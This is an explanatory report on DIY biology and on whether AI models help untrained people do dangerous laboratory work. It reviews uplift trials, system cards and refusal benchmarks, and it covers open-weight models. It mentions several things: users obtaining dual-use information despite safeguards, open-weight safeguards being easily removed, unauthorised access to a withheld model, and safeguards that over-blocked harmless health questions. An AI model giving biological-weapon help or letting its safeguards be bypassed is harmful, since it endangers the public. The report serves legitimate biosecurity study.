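# AI, Biological Misuse and Self-Policing in DIY Biology

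## What is DIY biology, and why does AI raise concern about it?

DIY (do-it-yourself) biology means biological experiments done outside universities, companies and research institutes, at home or in shared laboratories. Its practitioners extract DNA from strawberries, put new genes into harmless bacteria, build cheap copies of expensive lab equipment, make art and occasionally found companies. Many work in community labs, which admit the public and usually have house rules and safety training. Journalists often call DIY biologists biohackers, a loose name for any amateur or independent experimenter in biology, including people who experiment on themselves.

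Outsiders have long worried that a DIY biologist might make something dangerous. The usual reassurance is that dangerous biology is too hard for amateurs and that amateurs watch one another. Artificial intelligence bears on the first claim, because AI models can now explain laboratory work to anyone who asks and can help design biological molecules. The less protection the difficulty of the work provides, the more safety depends on self-policing, in which members of a community set norms, monitor one another's work, and correct or report those who break the norms.

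### Origins and size

The idea that the public could practise biotechnology took shape around 2000. After the first draft of the human genome, press articles predicted that amateurs would soon explore DNA as amateur astronomers explore the sky, according to *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013), a study for the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington. In 2005 Rob Carlson described in *Wired* how to set up a home lab. He had built one in his garage with equipment he bought online. Carlson was a professional researcher and had worked with the first synthetic biologists, who treat molecular biology as a branch of engineering.

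The movement got its name and a meeting place in 2008. *About DIYbio.org*, the organisation's own history, traces it to 24 May that year, when about 25 people met in the back room of a pub in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to ask whether molecular biology could be a hobby. The founders were Jason Bobe, who worked for the Harvard bioengineer George Church, and Mac Cowell, who worked for iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology. A dozen graduate students came, as did several software engineers, a few Harvard and MIT professors, and a teenager with his father. In April 2009 iGEM barred amateur teams, citing safety liability, and the DIY biologists responded by organising a working group on safety.

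The 2008 recession helped DIY biology grow. Shrinking biotech companies sold used equipment on eBay, the price of reading and writing DNA fell to a level hobbyists could afford, and many skilled graduates had free time. People who had started in kitchens and garages began to pool their money and rent premises. *The Global “DIYbio” Community* (Kuiken, 2020) dates the first community labs in the United States to December 2010. The first was in Brooklyn. BioCurious opened in Sunnyvale, California, in October 2011, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. By late 2013, Grushkin and colleagues had counted at least 14 community labs across Europe and North America. *DIY-Bio* (2016) gives DIYbio.org's own tally of local groups, many of which had no lab, as 35 in the United States and Canada, 26 in Europe and 11 elsewhere.

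Nobody knows how many people are involved in DIY biology. Grushkin and colleagues put the community at 3,000 to 4,000 in 2013, based on the number of subscribers to the DIYbio message board (then 3,300) and estimates of community labs. *Finding a Regulatory Balance for Genetic Biohacking* (Guerrini, Sherkow and Zettler) reports that the DIYbio Google Group had over 5,000 members in early 2020, and *Extra-institutional science* (Eireiner, 2025) gives a count of over 5,100. Guerrini and colleagues also cite a 2017 Brookings report's figure of 30,000 for the United States alone, but that figure includes "enthusiasts, followers, biohackers and citizen scientists", so it may count people who only read about the subject.

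Mailing lists are an unreliable way to count DIY biologists because they include subscribers who lost interest years ago and leave out anyone who never signed up. Guerrini and colleagues add that people drift in and out of these communities and that there is no agreement on what counts as biohacking. By any of the estimates, though, amateurs are few compared with professionals. At a symposium in 2010, the biologist Roger Brent estimated that more than 350,000 people had by then manipulated DNA, up from about 300 in 1975.

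### Community labs, home labs and self-experimenters

Self-policing depends on who can see the work. In a community lab, other members work nearby and can see what a person is doing, but someone working at home may have nobody around.

Grushkin and colleagues ran the first survey of the community, with 359 respondents, in early 2013. Respondents could name several workplaces. Of those who named any, 46 per cent used a community lab, 35 per cent a hackerspace (a shared workshop, mostly for electronics), 28 per cent an academic, corporate or government lab, and 26 per cent their home. Just 8 per cent, or 23 people, worked only at home, so Grushkin and colleagues called the solitary amateur a myth.

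The 8 per cent is a fair estimate of how many amateurs in the DIY biology community work only at home, but it does not reliably indicate how many work outside that community. The survey team found its respondents through the DIYbio message board, the online forums of hackerspaces and community labs, and community leaders, so people with no ties to any of these were unlikely to hear of the survey.

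Eireiner, a sociologist, ran another survey in 2021. Of the 107 people who said where they worked, 53 per cent used a community lab and 50 per cent used a private home lab. This suggests that home labs are not a mere curiosity, but home work may not have doubled since the earlier survey. The samples were small and self-selected, and the pandemic had shut many shared labs. Respondents could again tick several boxes, so the survey doesn't show how many worked only at home.

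Home labs are not always secret. *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner, 2025) draws on 23 interviews in Canada, Britain and Germany. The Canadians talked casually about their garage labs, while some Germans and Britons avoided the subject. Many of the people in the 2013 survey who worked at home discussed their projects avidly online. People who work in private and say nothing are harder to oversee. Guerrini and colleagues point out that even the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates many of the materials involved, may have trouble identifying violations by such people.

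Self-experimenters present nearly the opposite problem, because their work is easy to see but hard to influence. They inject themselves with genetic material in the hope of growing muscle or treating an infection, and some do it in front of an audience. The best known, Josiah Zayner, publicly injected himself with a homemade treatment for herpes. Many community biologists do not regard these people as colleagues, and several of Eireiner's Canadian interviewees insisted that Zayner's sort of biohacking and their own DIY biology were separate movements. Community norms have little influence on people who never accepted them. The danger is also mostly to the experimenter, which makes it largely a matter of biosafety, the prevention of accidents, whereas the concern about AI is chiefly one of biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate misuse.

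"Amateur" is a misleading word for much of this population. In 2013, 19 per cent of respondents had a doctorate-level degree and 27 per cent a master's. In 2021, 76 per cent held or were studying for a degree in the natural sciences. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a sceptical paper from 2014, argues that trained biologists do most of the sophisticated DIY work and that true amateurs struggle with even basic experiments. The work was also modest. Over the two years before the 2013 survey, 45 per cent of respondents had added a gene to bacteria and 13 per cent had synthesised a gene. Nearly all used organisms that do not cause disease. Twelve of 210 people had worked at the next level of precaution, most of them with human cell lines. The 2013 figures are now more than a decade old, and Grushkin and colleagues expected the community to become more skilled.

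Most amateur biologists have no harmful intent. They want to learn, tinker, teach or invent, and 73 per cent of the 2013 respondents favoured openness about their work. But the question of misuse concerns rare exceptions, and a survey of ordinary members is almost no help in finding them. Even if the 359 respondents had been a random sample, had been asked about their intentions and had all answered truthfully, finding no one with bad intentions would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate as high as about 0.8 per cent, or close to 30 people in a community of 3,500. The true number may well be zero, but such a survey could not establish that, so a safeguard against rare misuse has to rest on evidence other than the good character of most members.

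### Two kinds of AI

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of AI model that raise different concerns. A large language model (LLM) is a general model that reads and writes text, such as the one behind a chatbot. A biological design tool learns from biological data and predicts or designs proteins, genes or genomes.

Sandbrink argues that language models widen access to existing expertise. They gather scattered information, answer questions at the user's level, and may help a beginner troubleshoot an experiment. This helps actors from individuals to states do what experts can already do, but adds little to what the experts can do. Design tools increase the potential harm because they may allow the most capable groups to create agents worse than any found in nature. In 2023, using these tools well still required skills in both molecular biology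 and computing, and they could design only proteins with fairly simple functions.

Language models matter more to DIY biology than design tools do, because an amateur stands to gain more from tutoring than from designs that only a good laboratory could use. But Sandbrink also expected the two to be combined, with language models letting people use design tools through plain English, which would give more people access to the tools' more advanced capabilities. AI design tools have advanced since then. By August 2026, Wong and Tee (2026) were asking, in *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, whether safeguards were developing fast enough for AI that helps to design biological systems.

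Almost all the knowledge at issue is dual use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Vaccine research and weapons research, for example, draw on much of the same virology. A developer therefore cannot remove biology from a model without also removing much that doctors and students need. The important measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they already have, usually the internet. An alarming answer from a chatbot does not prove uplift, since the same answer may be in a textbook. Measuring uplift requires trials with a comparison group.

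Lack of information may also be a smaller obstacle than lack of tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Sandbrink's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. A virologist with a doctorate led its biological programme and had access to written protocols, but the programme failed, most likely because it lacked tacit knowledge. An AI assistant that troubleshoots might supply some of that knowledge. Sandbrink left open whether verbal instructions could be enough for people with little laboratory experience.

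Writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak barrier because not every route to misuse demands advanced skills. Automation might also lower this barrier. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments, so the person making the request needs less bench skill. Still, people built the lab, prepared its reagents and dealt with some of its breakdowns, and Turner cautions that the demonstration does not establish that novices can do dangerous work.

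How a developer releases a model also matters. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, and anyone can download, run and alter it. Users need not share their data with a third party, which the US telecommunications agency NTIA counts as a benefit, but this also means that no company sees what they ask. If a private model turns out to be dangerous, its owner can restrict it, as a commenter on *Public Weights?* (2023) observed, but a developer can't take back a model it has published.

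There is no consensus on how worried to be. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives rise to biological weapons"), which appeared in Japanese in September 2026, reports both the warnings of AI company leaders and the view of many scientists that present measures are enough. That same month, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) pointed out in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that guardrails are hard to build when no one knows how some AI systems will act.

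### The argument for self-policing

Formal controls, the rules and checks that laws, suppliers or AI companies impose, work better for screening materials than for judging people. Edward You represented the FBI when the US government drew up its 2010 guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), he recalls that the drafters asked what people were ordering and with what intent, but did much less about intent. A community of people who know one another might seem well placed to judge it.

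Grushkin and colleagues made the case in 2013. If someone in a shared lab works unsafely or with bad intentions, they wrote, the members alongside will probably be the first to notice and respond. The community also had codes of ethics and contacts at the FBI. One of Eireiner's Canadian interviewees went further and doubted that anyone could succeed at DIY biology without being part of the community. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

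1. A person attempting misuse must deal with the community.
2. Members will see the work.
3. They will recognise it as dangerous.
4. They will report it.
5. Someone will act in time.

Researchers can test each premise. For the first, they can look at how much people manage to do without contact with other amateurs, and whether those who have attempted misuse had such contact. For the second, they can compare what goes on in a lab with what its members know about. They could test recognition by showing practitioners descriptions of projects, some worrying and most not, and counting misses and false alarms. For reporting and response, they can check the records of labs and authorities, where those are open.

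Self-policing stops a given attempt only if all five premises hold, so its chance of success is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. If each step held 90 per cent of the time, self-policing would work about 59 per cent of the time; at 80 per cent, it would work about 33 per cent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out deterrence, which may keep a person who expects to be noticed from starting. Different steps can also fail for different people. Someone who works at home and tells no one may escape at the first step, while a self-experimenter who broadcasts everything can still ignore what the community says. Grushkin and colleagues claimed that the obstacles in a community lab together reduce the threat, not that they would stop a determined person.

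## Does AI help untrained people do dangerous biology?

AI models give untrained people a lot of help with written questions about biology, but it is less clear how much they help with laboratory work. In the largest public trial, 5.2 per cent of novices who had AI and the internet completed a demanding set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. The trial used models from mid-2025, and so few people in either group finished that it could have missed a moderate benefit.

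Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make something dangerous, so they rely on harmless stand-ins and written tests. The earliest studies found that AI helped little. In 2023, researchers compared written plans for biological attacks and found no significant difference between those by people with an LLM and those by people with only the internet, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saw no benefit from AI in its own laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024, though the tasks were fairly basic and even the internet-only participants did surprisingly well.

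### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the large trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It recruited 153 people, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

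Participants had five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks, which together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, were to keep human cells alive through several generations, to assemble pieces of DNA, and to produce a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The last task was to measure a quantity of RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to find a method and choose materials from a stocked laboratory themselves. The scientists who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

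Active Site also blocked participants' email and messaging, and let them read online forums but not post. The nine of the 153 participants who completed the core tasks therefore did so without technical advice from another person, although the organisers supplied the laboratory, materials and safety oversight.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
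| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, so a ratio above 1 means the AI group did better. Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure before the trial began. Four people in the AI group completed all three, as did five in the internet group. The interval around the resulting ratio is so wide that it is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances of success to a quarter or multiplying them by 2.6.

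The interval is so wide because the precision of such a comparison depends mostly on the number of successes, and there were only nine. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be significant under the trial's statistical test, so even a doubling from five to ten would have produced a null result.

The planners had expected many more people to finish, assuming success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. A panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

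The trial is evidence against a large effect in percentage points. The interval runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, which excludes the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected. It does not exclude a doubling, because doubling a small rate adds only a few points. The ratio may matter more for security. If AI raised the share of novices who could do something dangerous from one in a hundred to two in a hundred, it would add only one percentage point but double the number of capable people.

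More detailed measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 63 per cent of the internet-only group, a statistically significant difference. But excluding people who left early makes the randomised comparison less reliable, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for having tested several tasks. After seeing the results, they also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks while allowing for differences between tasks and between people. The model estimated that the AI group's success rate at a typical task of this kind would be 1.42 times the internet-only rate, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62, and gave an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped at all.

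They then split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps come in sequence, so a lead gained early in a task tends to carry over to later steps. The result does fit the view that AI helps novices get started. Many people in the internet group never began some tasks because they didn't find a method or work out what to ask for.

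Some of the trial's conditions made the work easier than a real attempt, and others made it harder. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or acquire anything, they did each task separately rather than as part of one project, and the models they used had no safety filters. Active Site also notes that the virus participants made is simpler to build than influenza. However, they had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concludes that nobody yet knows whether trials of this kind overstate or understate AI's real effect. The co-author also says the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

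### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had already run a similar study with far fewer people. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees who had never done such laboratory work to make common bacteria produce a human protein, which takes about three days. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

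On the first attempt, three of the five AI users finished, compared with one of the five others. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, four AI users had finished. The total for the other group is uncertain because the paper reports three, but its account of the separate attempts adds up to two. A subject expert also stepped in whenever someone got stuck, so neither group's results show what people can do unaided.

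Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with uplift. They doubt that such trials will ever be large enough for conventional statistics, because people differ so much in aptitude and motivation. They recommend recording in detail where and how AI helps. They observed, for example, that an earlier version of the assistant, which had voice and vision, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model did not make this mistake, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

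### Tests on screen

Effects are much larger when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by SecureBio and the company Scale AI, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems. They could use either several leading LLMs or only the internet. Ten people from outside science and engineering took the written tests, switching between the two conditions. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, did the coding and longer problems, each in only one condition.

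Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a little more than threefold. The gain is large and statistically solid, though most answers were still wrong. Participants were also overconfident. When AI users said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 per cent of the time. Most AI users reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

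On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with LLMs did better than experts without them. On a test about human pathogens, for instance, novices scored 41 per cent with LLMs and 10 per cent without, while experts scored 31 per cent. But the comparison was not equal, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had ample time. The best models working alone often beat the novices using them. On one widely used set of laboratory questions, the leading model scored 61 per cent alone, while novices with LLMs scored 42 per cent.

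One of the expert comparisons used SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems that arise in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions within the experts' own specialities. This shows that a model can identify what may have gone wrong in an experiment when an expert has written the question. The test does not measure whether a beginner can notice the problem, describe it properly and carry out the remedy, all of which are necessary, though people often cite the result as evidence that AI can replace an experienced colleague.

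Anthropic has also tested planning, which is closer to misuse than a quiz. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. People using the Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher and made fewer critical errors than people with only the internet. Anthropic calls such exercises imperfect proxies because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

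### Why the bench is different

Zhang's group and Active Site used many of the same models, including o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so newer or better models cannot explain the gap between the on-screen and laboratory results. The difference must lie mainly in the tasks and in how people used the models' help.

AI models answer best when questions are precise, and novices often cannot ask precise questions. Hong and colleagues point out that specialists write most biology benchmarks in technical language. Specialists can also tell when an answer is wrong or incomplete, and they know what to ask next. In the trial, neither how much people used the models nor how many pictures they uploaded predicted success at cell culture. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although photographs could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

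Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to see AI as less helpful, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

AI may help novices in on-screen tests partly by finding the right information, which is only the first step of an experiment. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI brought no benefit on one long virology problem, where the novices scored 53 per cent with it and 58 per cent without. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed to search for it. That is a plausible explanation for the result, but the participants' instructions for that problem also lacked a required section and some models refused to answer, which could have affected the scores.

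Laboratory work also consists of many steps, and one failure can ruin the whole. Uplift from AI should therefore compound if it helps at every step. If AI made a novice 20 per cent more likely to succeed at each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three would rise by 73 per cent. In the trial, however, the AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, one of the two hardest core tasks.

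Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Users' inexperience is probably not the whole reason AI helps less with laboratory work.

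### Is hands-on skill still the barrier?

Many biosecurity specialists think that the need for tacit knowledge protects the public more than secrecy does. Romero-Severson and colleagues hold that a lack of skill stops untrained people more often than a lack of knowledge. The Active Site trial is the best experimental evidence for this view. Participants had eight weeks in a stocked laboratory with full internet access, and half could also use the leading AI models of the day. Across both groups, 94 per cent failed to complete the core tasks.

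In a reply to this view published by SecureBio in October 2026, Jia and colleagues object that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can pick up basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without. Learning to follow a procedure reliably or recognise a common failure takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest routes to misuse do not require it.

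To argue that basic skills are within reach, the SecureBio scientists note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that 7,500 students compete in iGEM each year. These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of those people had teachers, tested procedures and colleagues nearby, so the figures are weak evidence about someone who works alone. Another limitation is that the scientists' time estimates rest on their own laboratory experience, about 60 years in total, rather than on measurement.

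The trial's results support each side on different tasks. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, which people normally learn from a mentor, and the organisers expected it to be difficult. Yet 55 per cent of the people without AI managed it within eight weeks, which Hong and colleagues say challenges the usual assumption about tacit knowledge. In the same group, only 18 per cent succeeded in assembling DNA and 12 per cent in producing a virus.

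Many of those failures began while participants were planning with the AI, before they reached the bench. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method before starting work at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having asked for the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which seemed to show that the rest had failed at the bench.

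However, many of the 56 had asked for an assortment of pieces that happened to include the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and four more used a method that could not work. That left 29 people whose plan could have succeeded. Twelve did succeed, which is 41 per cent of the 29, compared with 21 per cent of the original 56. The transcripts also showed that the models had often given incorrect advice.

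This changes the interpretation of the trial, though not its main result. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes account for part of the low uplift, and they acknowledge that nobody can tell how the other participants would have fared with a correct plan. The 41 per cent success rate among people who had one probably overstates how well the others would have done, since those who chose correctly may have been more capable in general. The hands-on work was still difficult, as 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. But better models can remove bad advice, and practical skill may matter less than the 94 per cent failure rate suggests.

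### What newer models change

Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to the co-author writing for METR, who would like to see such trials about twice a year. The 2026 models have improved on the weaknesses that the reanalysis identified. Rodriguez and colleagues found that they no longer make several of their predecessors' consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. Both changes should help novices in particular, which is a reason to expect more uplift at the bench, but Rodriguez and colleagues compared the models' advice, not what people achieve with it. In November 2026 they still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future studies.

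The newest models still have trouble with judgement that takes a scientist years to acquire. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 tasks built from the records of real experiments in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent saw what the laboratory knew at a certain point and had to decide what to do next, and the researchers scored its answer against the laboratory's actual decision. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the scoring criteria.

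The agents were good at interpreting past experiments but poor at choosing the next one. Yet Reilly and colleagues also found that one-sentence hints revealed knowledge the agents had failed to apply. A user experienced enough to supply such hints will therefore get more out of the same model than a beginner.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks in which an agent must interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI created the test because older ones use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments, ambiguous pictures and conflicting observations. Beginners who ask an AI model for help will usually send it results like these.

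Developers also publish their own assessments in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June, covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but judges that it falls short of the threshold for novel ones. The company says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models, and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic thinks the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability, and is uncertain how much it might speed up people who already have expertise.

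These are a company's judgements about its own products, based on several kinds of evidence, so they cannot replace a trial. Like the tests above, they support greater concern about people who already have skills or resources. The next card in the series, Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes further gains in scientific reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer than any model in the tests described here.

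Safeguards can also limit how much of a model's ability the public can use. The Active Site participants used models without safety filters. The public version of Fable 5 switches to a less capable model when users ask certain biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that made these switches about 85 per cent rarer, to stop obstructing harmless questions about health and education. An amateur with an ordinary account may therefore get less help than a trial participant with the same model would. The comparison is different for open-weight models, because users can alter them.

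### Novices or experts?

A trial average describes the typical novice, who is probably not the person to worry about. Success in the Active Site trial was concentrated in a few people. Five people in the internet group managed both DNA assembly and virus production, whereas fewer than two would be expected if success at one were unrelated to success at the other. People who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, with or without AI. Hong and colleagues found no type of participant whom AI helped more than others, but there were so few successes that they could check this only for cell culture.

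The case for worrying about novices is that there are so many of them. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the AI policy organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) considers AI that enables an additional 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti, who later became one of the trial's senior authors, estimates that without further safeguards this large uplift would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, adding roughly 12,000 expected deaths a year.

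Righetti's estimate of the higher probability is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 0.15 to 13 per cent. A panel of six subject experts and five forecasters gave a somewhat lower central figure of 0.6 per cent. The Active Site trial allows a rough comparison with the 10-point threshold. Its upper limit was a gain of 6.9 points, on a simpler virus and with every material provided, so the mid-2025 models probably fell short of the threshold, but this may not hold for the models of late 2026.

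The assumptions behind the estimate show why experts and novices raise different concerns. Righetti supposes that about 150,000 people hold a doctorate in laboratory biology and that AI would raise the share of them able to make such a virus from 20 to 40 per cent, adding 30,000 people. Among the 20 million or so graduates in science and engineering, the share would rise from 1 to 11 per cent, adding two million. Righetti also assumes that, without AI, someone with the doctorate is about ten times as likely to try as a graduate. On these assumptions, and before allowing for people who would be caught, the biologists account for more of the expected attempts now, but the graduates would account for several times as many as the biologists with the imagined AI.

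So novices account for most of the risk only if AI gives them a very large boost. If the boost is small, most of the risk comes from people who are already close to being able to do harm, and there are good reasons to think AI helps them more. Righetti's figures assume that an expert has far fewer obstacles left to overcome. An expert can also reject a bad answer and knows which details to include in a question. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI has sped up trained researchers' work in other studies but did so little for the novices in their own study.

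One weakness of the argument is that an expert may not need the help. AI saves time for someone who can already do the work, and perhaps gives them ideas, but it does not make them newly capable. Settling the matter would take laboratory trials with experienced people, which are harder to run. The METR article says that expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight. It urges researchers to begin pilots now.

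Many DIY biologists have scientific training and would have had too much laboratory experience to enter the Active Site trial, but few have the resources of the attackers who concern Anthropic most. The trial's low completion rates are therefore a poor guide to what a skilled amateur could do with AI. Active Site has proposed extending its method to people with more training, such as doctoral students.

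## What changes when anyone can download the model?

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can make the model refuse questions, record how people use it, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all these powers over anyone who runs a copy. Estimates put the best open-weight models three to ten months behind the best closed ones, so a safeguard used only on closed models delays public access to a new ability by about that long.

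### What a company can still control

Large models need expensive hardware, so many people use open-weight models through a hosting service instead of running a private copy. The hosting service has some of the same powers as the developer of a closed model.

| | Closed model | Open weights through a host | Open weights on the user's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The company can tighten or relax them | They depend on the model and the host | The user can remove them |
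| Records of use | The company can keep them | The host can keep them | Only the user has them |
| Bans | The company can close an account | The host can too, but the user can go elsewhere | Nobody can ban the user |
| Withdrawal | The company can switch the model off | The host can drop it, but other hosts may not | Nobody can recall the copy |

Developers of closed models usually train them to decline hazardous requests and add separate programs, called classifiers, that check what users ask and what the model answers. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models from ten developers, using 398 expert-written prompts about hazardous or dual-use topics and 144 about harmless biology. The most cautious model refused almost all the hazardous prompts, the least cautious fewer than 10 per cent, and the best open-weight model fewer than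 half.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that users can often undo an open-weight model's safeguards after release with little effort, though the amount varies.

Refusals on closed models change too, but the company makes the change and it reaches every user. In the three months when SecureBio was finishing its study, Google added checks outside its Gemini 3.1 Pro model, and refusals of hazardous prompts rose by almost 30 per cent. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less likely to refuse over the same period.

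A company can also fix a fault before the public uses the model. OpenAI gave SecureBio early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra to test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its classifiers off, rarely refused a certain kind of hazardous request. OpenAI then supplied a version that always refused such requests. The developer of an open-weight model can make the same fix in its next release, but people who prefer the faulty version can keep it.

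The loss of records may affect behaviour as well as detection. In a 2023 online debate about public weights, one participant pointed out that a person with bad intentions takes a risk by questioning an expert, who may become suspicious and alert someone. Asking a company's chatbot carries a similar risk, because the company may be watching. With a model on their own computer, the person can try as many times as they like without that fear. For an amateur who works alone, the AI company may be the only outsider able to notice a worrying series of questions.

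Closed access can also fail. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it only to vetted cybersecurity partners. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, mentions reports of unauthorised access within days. Still, a company that finds an intruder using its service can cut off their access, which it can't do to someone who has the weights.

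### The case for openness, and the replies

Supporters of open weights argue that the relevant biology is already in textbooks and journals, so a model that repeats it adds little. In the 2023 debate, a SecureBio researcher replied that people use a model as a cheap expert rather than as a library. When new to a laboratory, the researcher had seldom needed to ask how to hold a pipette. It was more useful to ask a senior student how to check whether an experiment had worked, and a newcomer can now ask a model instead.

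A critic estimated in response that people could phrase more than 80 per cent of the relevant laboratory questions innocently, and that closed models would answer them too. If so, restricting open models would achieve little unless closed models also stopped teaching biology.

The argument about public information is a good objection to any safeguard that judges one question at a time. It is weaker against a company that reviews everything a user has asked, since individually harmless questions may form a worrying pattern. This review requires records, so the argument doesn't settle whether records matter.

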